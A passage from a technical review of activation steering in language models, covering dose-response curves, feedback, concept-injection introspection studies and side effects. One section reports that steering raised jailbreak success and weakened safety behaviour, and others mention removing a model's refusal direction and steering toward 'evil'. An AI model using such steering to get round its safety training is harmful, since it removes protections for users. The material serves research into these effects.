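Feedback also makes the average curve steeper, but the curve remains smooth. The log-odds of the fifth sentence rise by about 3 to 3.6 per unit of strength instead of 2.

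The same rule can produce what looks like hysteresis. If the researcher switches steering off after three on-concept sentences, the fourth sentence has log-odds of −4 + 6 = 2, or an 88% chance of staying on-concept. At zero strength with no earlier on-concept sentences, the chance is 2%. Behaviour that outlasts steering is therefore weak evidence for a self-sustaining state in the activations.

Real feedback is probably less regular than in the derivation, where each sentence adds the same amount. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied a related effect, the repetition loops of GPT-2 and Pythia models. As a loop continued, the amount by which the repeated token's logit exceeded its best competitor's grew, then levelled off. Feedback can also oppose steering, as when Llama-3.3-70B detected that its answer was off topic and started again. Feedback could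 also account for the bimodal scores in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*.

### What remains when steering stops

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports that steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, across four models and five tasks. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" as its first word and went on to refuse without further steering. Feedback easily explains this case, but it less obviously explains why early steering still influenced the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect carried by the generated words.

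A short intervention could also have a lasting effect through the cache, and *VERS* (2026) measures how much the cache contributes. The method adds a vector at the paragraph breaks of a reasoning model's answers, partly to reduce expressions of doubt. The researchers took 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each through the model with and without steering, keeping the words the same. For the 1% of tokens directly after a steered break, steering changed their probability by a median factor of 793. The probabilities of the other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, changed very little. So in this model, any lasting effect must come mainly through the text. The result may not carry over to a vector added at the end of the prompt, a position that every word of the answer can attend to.

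Neither experiment looks for a self-sustaining state between layers, but Shih, Winnicki and Darve did in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They used vectors for simple language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed. If those layers had amplified the task into a self-sustaining state, the effect should have remained after the subtraction.

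In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. This counts against early ignition, at least for these tasks. But the subtraction is itself a strong intervention. If later layers had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the activation in the opposite direction and might switch off a state that had formed.

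The same study allows a rough check of whether the response follows a straight line. Shih and colleagues measured how far steering moved the log-probabilities towards the right answer, as a share of the shift produced by copying the model's own activations into all the remaining layers. The full vectors reached 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama. They also shrank the vectors to the size of a natural change in activation, about 77 times smaller in Qwen and 26 times smaller in Llama. A proportional response would then be 0.007 in Qwen and 0.032 in Llama, and they measured 0.007 and 0.017. Both results fit a straight line within their margins of error, but those margins also include zero, so the response could instead be flat at first.

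### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would use prompts where the concept is absent and compute the log-odds of a set of concept words from the next-token logits after a fixed text. This avoids both pass/fail scoring and feedback. The dose would start at zero and rise in small steps. Steps of 0.01 in relative strength would put more than 30 doses in the region that was flat for the Eiffel Tower.

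The experiment needs whole dose-response curves because results at a single dose can be misleading. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the ratio between the effects of steering in agent tasks and in chat ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending only on the dose. Fitting different S-shaped curves to the same data also changed the estimated shift between the two settings by up to a factor of three. The researcher should therefore judge the shape from the measured points for each prompt, and align the curves at their midpoints before averaging.

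At every dose, the researcher would also record the activations at all later layers. On the first view, movement along the concept's direction at each layer should grow in proportion to the dose. The other two views predict a flat stretch and a border that sharpens from layer to layer. Steering at a middle layer as well should then give a softer border.

A forward pass is deterministic, so the test for bimodality needs a little random noise added before the steered layer. Suppose this noise has the same effect as varying the dose with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the first view's example, most trials at the half-maximal strength would then have probabilities between 43% and 57%. If the rise from 10% to 90% instead took only 0.02 units of dose, 84% of trials would end below 10% or above 90%. Two groups therefore mean that the rise is narrow compared with the noise, so the researcher has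 to report the size of the noise.

Testing random vectors of equal length would show whether the response is specific to the concept or occurs with any large push. The results of Shih and colleagues suggest testing vectors for other concepts as well. In their Llama experiment, only the task's own vector clearly moved the model towards the right answer, and a random vector moved it away. In Qwen, a random vector reached 0.18, but the vector for a different task reached 0.67, more than the correct task's vector. Random vectors also help to separate the views, because if the network corrects errors, the response to a random vector should stay flat for especially long at the start.

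A second part would let the model write freely, with the dose rising during some answers and falling during others. The difference from the fixed-text results would measure feedback. The researcher could also replace a steered text with an unsteered one of the same length halfway through, or the reverse, and recompute the cache. If the behaviour follows the text, the researcher doesn't need to assume a lasting internal state.

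Researchers should fix the criteria before the experiment. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this when searching for switches between behaviours. They checked coherence at every dose and used a rule to classify each curve as steady change, a switch between coherent behaviours, or breakdown. For their main results they also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

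If log-odds change linearly with steering strength on most single prompts, and later layers change proportionally, that would support the first view and leave little for the other two to explain. If the activations stay flat at first and then switch sharply, that would be strong evidence against the first view. Error correction and ignition both allow that result, but only ignition also requires the concept to become available to many different tasks at the same steering strength.

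## Do effects on different tasks begin at the same strength?

If steering causes ignition, the model's reports, reasoning and choices should all begin to change at the same steering strength. If activations change smoothly instead, each task can have its own threshold, because the tasks start from different log-odds.

Suppose three tasks follow the rule log-odds = b + 8x, where x is the internal level of a concept and only b differs between tasks. If x equals the steering strength, each task reaches 50% at a different strength, −b/8. If x instead ignites, staying at 0.05 until the steering strength reaches 0.6 and then jumping to 0.95, all three tasks change at 0.6.

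| Starting point b | Dose for 50% if x rises smoothly | Probability just below 0.6 with ignition | Probability just above 0.6 with ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 17% | 99.6% |
| −4 | 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| −6 | 0.75 | 0.4% | 83% |

Error correction could produce either a shared threshold or different ones. The tasks will share a threshold if the layers that cancel small additions come before every process that uses the concept, but not if each process has its own error correction. A common threshold would be strong evidence against the smooth view, but it couldn't distinguish ignition from error correction.

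### One swap, many answers

The best evidence that a single internal change can affect many tasks comes from swaps in the J-space, which consists of sparse combinations of directions that correspond to words a model is poised to output. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation points along the J-lens vectors for two words, exchanged the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

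In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by a question. The researchers swapped "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said the passage was in French. It gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author.

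However, when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, answers to questions about the language changed with the swap on nearly every trial, while continuation and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so a concept can be present in the J-space without a task depending on it.

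A test with line lengths gave a similar result. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the line length the model reported changed from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. But the swap didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued the text.

These exceptions aren't evidence against ignition, because workspace theory predicts that well-practised routines run without the workspace. But a swap at one strength shows only that several tasks were past their thresholds at that strength, not that they share a threshold. In the example above, a smoothly rising concept also brings all three tasks to between 77% and 99% at a strength of 0.9.

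Gurnee and colleagues tried two strengths in a broader test. They swapped one country for another in prompts about its capital, its language, its continent and one other property, and did the same for months, animals and number words. The test covered 16 functions in 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely one in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%.

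At least 25 trials therefore needed more than the original strength, and 91 failed even at double strength. This is consistent with ignition if thresholds differ between concepts but not between functions. Researchers would have to check each swap, such as France for China, to see whether all four functions start working at the same strength. The success rate for each function can't show this because it combines 12 different swaps.

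The size of a swap also varies from trial to trial. If c_s and c_t are the activation's values along the old and new concepts' vectors v_s and v_t, exchanging them adds

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

Swapping one concept for another is ordinary steering with the vector v_t − v_s, at a strength that depends on the model's activation, so the dose is small when the old concept is only weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens vectors matched the activations most closely, and poorly for number words, whose vectors matched least. Some of the apparent differences between tasks may therefore be differences in dose.

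### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's content by deleting the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token in a band of layers. They kept the components for words the model was likely to write next, so that the test would measure internal reasoning rather than the ability to produce a particular word.

They tested light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation on 14 tasks. Even the heavy version hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements or finding an answer in a given text, but performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without ablation. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, probably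 because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

The losses show which tasks rely on the J-space, but not how strong a concept must be to become available to them. Light, medium and heavy ablation differ in the range of layers ablated, not in the amount removed at each layer. A task may fail only under heavy ablation because it uses the J-space in layers that the lighter versions leave intact. Researchers could measure a dose response by keeping the layers fixed and removing 10%, 20% and so on of each component.

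### Asking whether the model notices

Concept injection gives the steered model a new task, answering questions about the steering itself. Lindsey (2025) introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

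Lindsey computed one vector as the difference between activations for text in capitals and activations for ordinary text. When this vector was injected, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used a suitable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

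The most effective layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. In a related test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but said it was intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. This effect was strongest in an earlier layer. The same dose could therefore be above the threshold for one kind of self-report and below it for another, depending on the layer.

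*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested an open-weight model, Gemma3-27B, with many more concepts. The best overall results came from steering at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4. At that setting, the model reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average, across 500 concepts with 100 trials each. It did so in every trial for "garlic" and in none for "silk". At a strength of 2, the average was 10.8%.

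The rates for individual concepts were roughly bimodal. The model reported 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 concepts in none. A smooth response could produce much of this pattern, even though it looks like a switch. If the log-odds of noticing were normally distributed across concepts, with a median of −0.85 (a probability of 30%, the measured median) and a standard deviation of 2.5, the average rate would be about 39% and about 56 concepts would exceed 90%. Both figures are close to the measured values.

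Under the normal distribution, about 30 concepts would have no detections in 100 trials, which is half the measured number. The extra zeros could come from a flat start for some concepts, but the normal distribution may also be the wrong shape. These groups consist of different concepts, so they aren't the bimodality that ignition predicts, which would appear across trials with the same concept.

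Higher strengths also make the text less coherent, and studies differ in how they score incoherent answers. Macar and colleagues' judge counted them as failures to detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, excluded them. If half the answers at some strength are incoherent and 60% of the rest report an injection, the detection rate is 30% by the first method and 60% by the second.

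### Noticing, naming and writing

The studies allow a rough comparison between noticing an injection and naming the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts in two larger open-weight models and averaged the results over several strengths. The table shows their results at the best layer for each measure, alongside Macar and colleagues' results at a fixed strength.

| Study | Model | Strength | Noticed | Noticed and named |
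|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction | 2 | 63.8% | 24.1% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

In this table, the rate of correct naming can't exceed the rate of reported injections, because a correct name counts only if the model also reported an injection. Macar and colleagues avoided this restriction by starting the answer with a statement that the model had detected a thought, leaving it to complete only the name. In a sample of 100 concepts at strength 4, the model then named the concept correctly in 57.7% of trials, but without the prefilled statement it reported an injection in only 39.5%. The model can therefore name a concept in cases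 where it wouldn't have reported an injection.

Noticing an injected concept and naming it also depend on different layers. Macar and colleagues found that noticing worked best in Gemma when they injected the concept in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same difference in Qwen, but not in Llama, where layer 30 was best for both. They argue that models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

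Their other experiments support this separation. When the model had written the injected word before the question, correct naming increased more than noticing at every layer. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, naming became much rarer, but noticing didn't depend on continued steering in the same way. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also describes introspection as partial, because models can sense the strength of an injection but not its source. A graded internal signal would explain a graded sense of strength more easily than an all-or-none signal would.

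In Gemma, Macar and colleagues traced noticing to a two-stage process. Soon after the injection, many features respond more strongly as the dose rises, and they suppress a smaller group of later features that promote the answer "no". When the researchers reset the most important of these later features to their unsteered values, noticing fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming with the prepared opening fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The threshold for noticing thus seems to arise largely in a process that naming depends on much less.

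In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a different task. They added a vector at one of ten tokens and asked smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models which token they had changed, with "none" as an option. The models chose the correct token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guesses among the ten. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two other heads influenced which token it chose. Resetting the first group could suppress the report even when the other heads still carried information about which token had been changed.

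A vector can also change the text without the model reporting an injection. At strength 4, Gemma never reported an injection of "mirrors", but in one denial it began to discuss the limits of self-perception. The reverse happened when Gurnee and colleagues injected "lightning" into the user's part of a conversation. Claude named lightning when it described the injected thought, but the injection didn't make it write the word earlier in its answer. So effects on writing and self-report don't begin in a fixed order.

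This doesn't rule out ignition. A concept could enter the workspace at one strength and still go unreported because the model strongly tends to answer "no". Results from removing Gemma's refusal direction, which is linked to refusing requests, support this possibility. At the same strength of 2, the removal raised noticing about sixfold, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A report is therefore a poor marker of when a concept becomes available, because the last step before the answer has its own threshold.

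### A sharp threshold after training

The steepest dose-response curve for detecting injected concepts comes from models trained for the task. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report and name injected concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% correctly, with no false reports. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections below a strength of 1 and more than 90% by a strength of 2.

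Rivera and Africa had predicted such a threshold from a simple detector that doesn't ignite. Steering adds a signal in proportion to its strength, α, ordinary variation between prompts adds noise, and the detector responds when the total exceeds a cutoff. For example, if the signal is 3α and the cutoff is 4.5, both in standard deviations of the noise, the detector responds in 0.1% of cases at α = 0.5, 7% at 1, 50% at 1.5 and 93% at 2. This reproduces the main features of the measured curve, even though the signal grows linearly.

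The internal change caused by steering also looks gradual. In Gemma, it turned towards a shared "detection" direction over the layers after the injection. Its cosine similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41, without a jump at any layer. Because these measurements compare layers rather than doses, a concept could still need a minimum steering strength before this rotation led the model to report it.

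### Is it introspection?

How to interpret these thresholds depends on whether the models' reports reflect their internal state, since steering might simply make "yes" more likely. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Victor Godet in which steering Mistral-22B shifted answers towards "yes" about as much on control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection or entropy?* also tests whether injection makes "yes" more likely on unrelated questions, and concludes that current open-source models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

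Lederman and Mahowald found a more specific bias in Qwen. At many layers, injection made the model about as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself, but it didn't make the model generally answer "yes" to simple questions. Even at layer 30 and strength 6, where its claims about itself were more frequent, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

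The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model reports an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen 32B model. The model reported an injection in 0.3% of cases. This rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about introspection in language models, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. According to the blog post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague, poetic and even technically wrong explanations had similar effects on the logits.

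The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% is a shift of 5.4 in log-odds. The prompt could simply be adding to the log-odds, as examples do in Bigelow and colleagues' law. The same addition would raise false reports from 0.003% to 0.6%, which fits the small increase if there were almost none to begin with. The prompt could therefore have produced the large difference between the two percentages without switching on a new process. The rise does show that the threshold for reporting can move a long way while the injected vector stays the same.

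Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of these experiments, repeated existing designs on a wide range of models, and called the results "fairly messy". One complication is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI, regardless of what they detect. Shiller finds that such factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are proprietary models, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way, so Shiller thinks the companies need to show that their models are different.

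There is still a reasonable case that models detect something. Lederman and Mahowald found no false reports in 80 trials without injection, and at some layers claims about injected thoughts clearly exceeded all the control claims. Even when the models answered "no", the odds of "yes" over "no" at intermediate layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. A general push towards "yes" also can't explain how Zou and colleagues' models found the changed token, since that task didn't have a yes-or-no answer. Random vectors of the same length didn't produce correct locations, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the result either.

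The evidence that models detect an unusual state is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are aware of a particular concept. These two effects may not share a threshold, because the steering strength at which a model starts to detect something unusual could be unrelated to the strength at which it can use the concept in reasoning.

### One vector, many tasks, one dose axis

None of these experiments tests one vector on several tasks at closely spaced strengths. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on many tasks, but at no more than two strengths. The concept injection studies used more strengths but measured only noticing and naming, which are both kinds of report. Rivera and Africa measured noticing and also steered the same models towards wrong factual answers. But they used different vectors for the two tasks, and they tested steering towards wrong answers only at strengths from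 4 to 32, all above the threshold for noticing in Gemma.

A better experiment would add one concept vector to the activations of a shared passage and then ask different questions about the passage. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so at a given dose the passage's activations are the same whichever question follows. If the concept ignites while the model processes the passage, every question starts from the same ignited state.

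The tasks should include naming the concept, making an inference that needs it, making a choice that it should influence, and reporting whether anything is unusual. Continuing the passage would be a comparison task, since it may not use the workspace. For each task, the researcher would compute the log-odds of fixed one-token answers at closely spaced doses, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section, and stay well below the dose at which the text breaks down.

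Similar midpoints alone wouldn't show ignition, because tasks that change smoothly can have the same ratio of starting log-odds to slope by chance. The researcher could distinguish the two cases by rewording one question so that the probability of the answer starts closer to 50%. In the three-task example, adding 2 to a task's starting log-odds lowers its midpoint by 0.25 if the change is smooth, but leaves the jump at 0.6 if there is ignition.

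Comparing passages would provide another test. If a concept ignites at 0.5 in one passage and at 0.7 in another, all the tasks that read from the workspace should jump at 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. On the smooth view, a passage can also make all the tasks easier or harder, but their midpoints should still differ from one another. Researchers should therefore compare thresholds within each passage before averaging.

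## Side effects and breakdown at high strength

Steering also changes things the researcher wants to leave alone, from the fluency of the text to the model's answers on exams. The three views differ on where these side effects begin. If activations change smoothly, side effects grow from the smallest dose but may be too small to notice at first. If later layers correct small disturbances, they should also prevent most of the harm until the activation leaves its plateau. If a concept ignites, many tasks should change at the strength where it enters the workspace. The available measurements best fit side effects that grow from the smallest dose, but few are precise enough to rule out a flat response at low doses.

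### Harm grows with the square of a small dose

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this average. For their simplified network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a small dose raises the cross-entropy by about

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα².

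Here V is the variance of M(z) over the model's unsteered predictions, averaged over all contexts, and M(z) determines how much steering raises the logit of token z. At small doses, the harm grows with the square of the dose, so doubling the dose quadruples the harm, and reversing the vector does about as much harm as adding it.

In the proof, the slope of the cross-entropy is the difference between two averages of M, one weighted by the steered token probabilities and the other by how often the tokens occur in the data. A perfectly trained model predicts the frequencies in the data, so without steering the difference is zero and the curve starts level. As α grows, steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the difference grows and the curve bends upwards.

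The made-up vocabulary of "the", "glad" and "ecstatic" shows the limits of the rule. The table is based on the assumption that the unsteered model predicts the text perfectly, so "glad" and "ecstatic" together actually make up 2% of the text.

| α | Probability of the joy words | Increase in cross-entropy | Increase by the rule ½Vα² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
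| 0.4 | 4.5% | 0.0095 | 0.0071 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 5.8 | 0.7 |

At low doses, the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to α, while the harm grows with its square, so a small dose does little harm relative to its effect. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the harm by 4.3, close to the factor of 4 this rule predicts, but going from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 9.3, so the rule fails well before the joy words dominate the output.

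Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of language models on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the curve of cross-entropy against steering strength α was U-shaped around α = 0, which agrees with a quadratic trend that von Rütte and colleagues reported in 2024. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also steered the models towards "evil", using a recipe from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), and found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell as steering strength increased.

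Exam scores are much less sensitive to small losses than cross-entropy is. In the example, a dose of 0.1 changes the log-probability of a single token by about 0.03 in either direction. Averaging over a million independent tokens reduces the sampling error to about 0.00003, far less than the 0.0005 increase in cross-entropy. A score of 60% on 300 exam questions has a sampling error of almost 3 percentage points. A smooth, quadratic loss can therefore look like a harmless range followed by a threshold when it is measured with an exam.

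A U-shaped curve alone doesn't rule out error correction by later layers. If those layers cancelled small additions so well that log-odds changed only in proportion to α³ near zero, the harm would grow as α⁶. That curve is also U-shaped, but flatter at the bottom. Doubling a very small dose would then multiply the harm by 64 instead of 4, so testing a few closely spaced low doses could distinguish the two cases.

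### Why the damage levels off

In the simplified network, cross-entropy keeps rising without limit. In the example it gains almost 3 for each further unit of α. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises. Each layer normalises its input before it computes anything, so it can add only a limited amount to the residual stream, however large the steering vector becomes. At extreme strengths αv outweighs everything else in the stream, and the final normalisation removes its length. The logits therefore approach

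W·LN(v),

or W·LN(−v) for negative doses, where W is the matrix that turns activations into logits and LN is the normalisation. The prompt no longer appears in the expression. The model gives the same next-token probabilities after every text, and the cross-entropy stays at whatever level those probabilities produce. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found such plateaus at both ends of their measured curves.

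The prompt's influence fades gradually as steering strength increases. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and later layers add nothing, normalisation divides both the original content and the steering term by √(1 + η²), where η is the relative strength. The original content shrinks by only 0.5% at η = 0.1, but by 90% at η = 10. While η is small, the loss grows roughly with the square of η.

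### Losses of general ability

Researchers noticed early on that strong steering has side effects. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) warned that steering vectors can lower a model's performance. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the loss in some cases was about as large as that from halving pre-training compute. Stickland and colleagues reduced the side effects by training the model before steering it, so that the vector changed its predictions on harmless inputs as little as possible.

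In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a test of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering any of them by a factor between −5 and 5 had no significant effect on MMLU accuracy. Small doses may cause no loss of capability, or the loss may grow with the square of the steering factor and be too small in this range for MMLU to detect.

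*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusal made it reject more safe requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning benchmarks. The steered model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals did not cause the lower scores.

In the broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models and up to 500 concepts. They averaged eleven measures of language quality, ability and safety into one side-effect score. For methods with an adjustable strength, this score generally rose with the intended effect. Any steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a prompt written for the concept also had larger side effects. The curves plot side effects against the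 intended effect rather than steering strength, so they show how much harm accompanies a given effect better than they show the strength at which harm begins.

One result suggests that harm and the intended effect have separate dose-response curves. Gemma-2-2B was steered with difference-of-means vectors at one fixed strength, and its answers were graded from 0 to 2. In English, the concept grade rose by 0.31, while relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept grade rose by the same 0.31 on average, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much as in English, by 0.61 and 0.58. This would be hard to explain if a single internal switch controlled both the intended effect and the harm.

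Steering can reduce a model's abilities even when its text stays coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They chose layers and strengths that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. At these settings, adding the vector with a fixed strength already lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths.

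Steering can also cause more problems as a conversation gets longer. When Herbster and colleagues steered a model towards compassion for ten turns, its coherence declined as the conversation went on, and it repeated itself more than without steering. In five-turn conversations about honesty, coherence held up but repetition still increased. The highest strength that works for one answer may therefore be too high for a long conversation. The researchers had more success with methods that steer only some tokens.

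### Spill-over to related concepts

Steering can also change behaviours other than the target in an orderly way, without any general loss of ability. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Steering towards sadness raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings.

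The spill-over between emotions followed how they were related. The researchers placed each emotion on a map according to the model's ratings, and the map closely resembled one that psychologists had made from human ratings. The distance between two emotions on the map correlated with the spill-over between them at 0.65. Happiness and surprise formed one cluster, and the four other emotions formed another. Steering towards an emotion raised the ratings of others in its cluster but had no effect on average on those in the other cluster. If the spill-over came from general breakdown, it would not be expected to follow these clusters.

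The researchers also steered with the weights of linear regressions that predicted the model's ratings from its activations. Difference-of-means vectors spilled over less than the regression vectors, but their maximum effect on the target emotion was smaller. The doses also differed, and the regression vectors worked only when added to seven layers at once, because later layers cancelled an addition to a single layer.

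Similarity between steering vectors is generally a poor guide to spill-over from one behaviour to another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affected one another in three models, and similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Many effects were also asymmetric. Steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B, while steering towards B weakened A.

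Such asymmetry can arise in a linear model, without a threshold or a switch. Suppose the log-odds of behaviours A and B depend linearly on the activation, with weight vectors w_A and w_B. Adding A's steering vector v_A at strength α changes the log-odds of B by α(w_B·v_A), while adding B's vector v_B at the same strength changes the log-odds of A by α(w_A·v_B). These changes can have opposite signs because a behaviour's weight vector need not match its steering vector. The similarity between v_A and v_B doesn't depend on w_A or w_B, so it can fail to predict these effects.

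In this linear picture, spill-over grows in proportion to the dose. If α = 1 shifts a related concept by 0.5 in log-odds and raises cross-entropy by 0.1, then α = 0.1 shifts the concept by 0.05 and raises cross-entropy by only about 0.001. At low doses, steering is therefore more likely to change related behaviours than to reduce the model's ability.

### Weaker safety behaviour

Steering can disturb safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering increased the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, typically changed by less than 5%, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the result. Herbster and colleagues also cite SteeringSafety, a benchmark in which changes to the intended trait often came with unintended changes in other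 behaviours.

On the first view, even a vector with a harmless purpose can have this effect, because it only has to lower the log-odds of refusal a little. If the model refuses a request with log-odds of 6, a reduction of 1 lowers the chance of refusal from 99.8% to 99.3%. If another prompt has already lowered the log-odds to 0, the same reduction lowers the chance from 50% to 27%. A safety test that uses only plainly harmful requests could therefore miss a change that matters for less clear-cut ones.

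The same reasoning would apply to a random vector that happened to lower the log-odds of refusal. Comparing the intended vector with many random vectors of the same length would show how much of the lost safety depends on the concept and how much would result from any disturbance of that size to the activations.

### Angle, length and the rest of the activation

Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering methods and found that rotation, which changes an activation's direction but keeps its length fixed, can do more harm than addition. This is despite their finding that a concept's information lies almost entirely in the activation's direction, which seems to favour rotation.

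One study steered seven models at three quarters of their depth, using two methods that turn every activation to the same angle with the concept's vector. One method adds as much of the vector as the angle requires and lets the activation grow longer, while the other rotates the activation without changing its length. The results were similar at small angles, but at large angles rotation raised perplexity much more and usually lowered MMLU accuracy more, while the intended effect was comparable on average.

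An activation of length 100 at right angles to the vector can be turned by about 44 degrees through either addition or rotation. Addition contributes 98 units along the vector and leaves the original 100 unchanged, so the length becomes 140. Rotation produces 70 units along the vector and reduces the original content to 71. Making the rotated activation 20% longer raises these to 84 and 86. A lengthening of this size produced the 1.8-fold improvement in perplexity mentioned earlier, while the measures of the intended effect stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of each other across all the lengths tested.

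In all three versions, the concept and the original content are in the same proportion, and only proportions affect the next layer because it normalises its input. This counts against Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that a fixed length leaves too little room for information other than the concept. The difference between the versions must therefore arise afterwards. Whatever the later layers add has less weight in a longer activation, so the extra length may protect the text by damping their response to an unusual input. This explanation follows from the architecture but still needs to be tested directly.

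Activation length also matters less for ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token. When Aparin and Gaintseva scaled the steered activations back to their original length, perplexity hardly changed. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserved length but raised perplexity far more at high doses. One possible reason is that the first token of a prompt has an unusually long activation in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a vector of length 50 turns an activation of length 100 by 27 degrees but one of length 1,000 by only 3, whereas a fixed rotation turns both by the same angle.

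### Telling influence from breakdown

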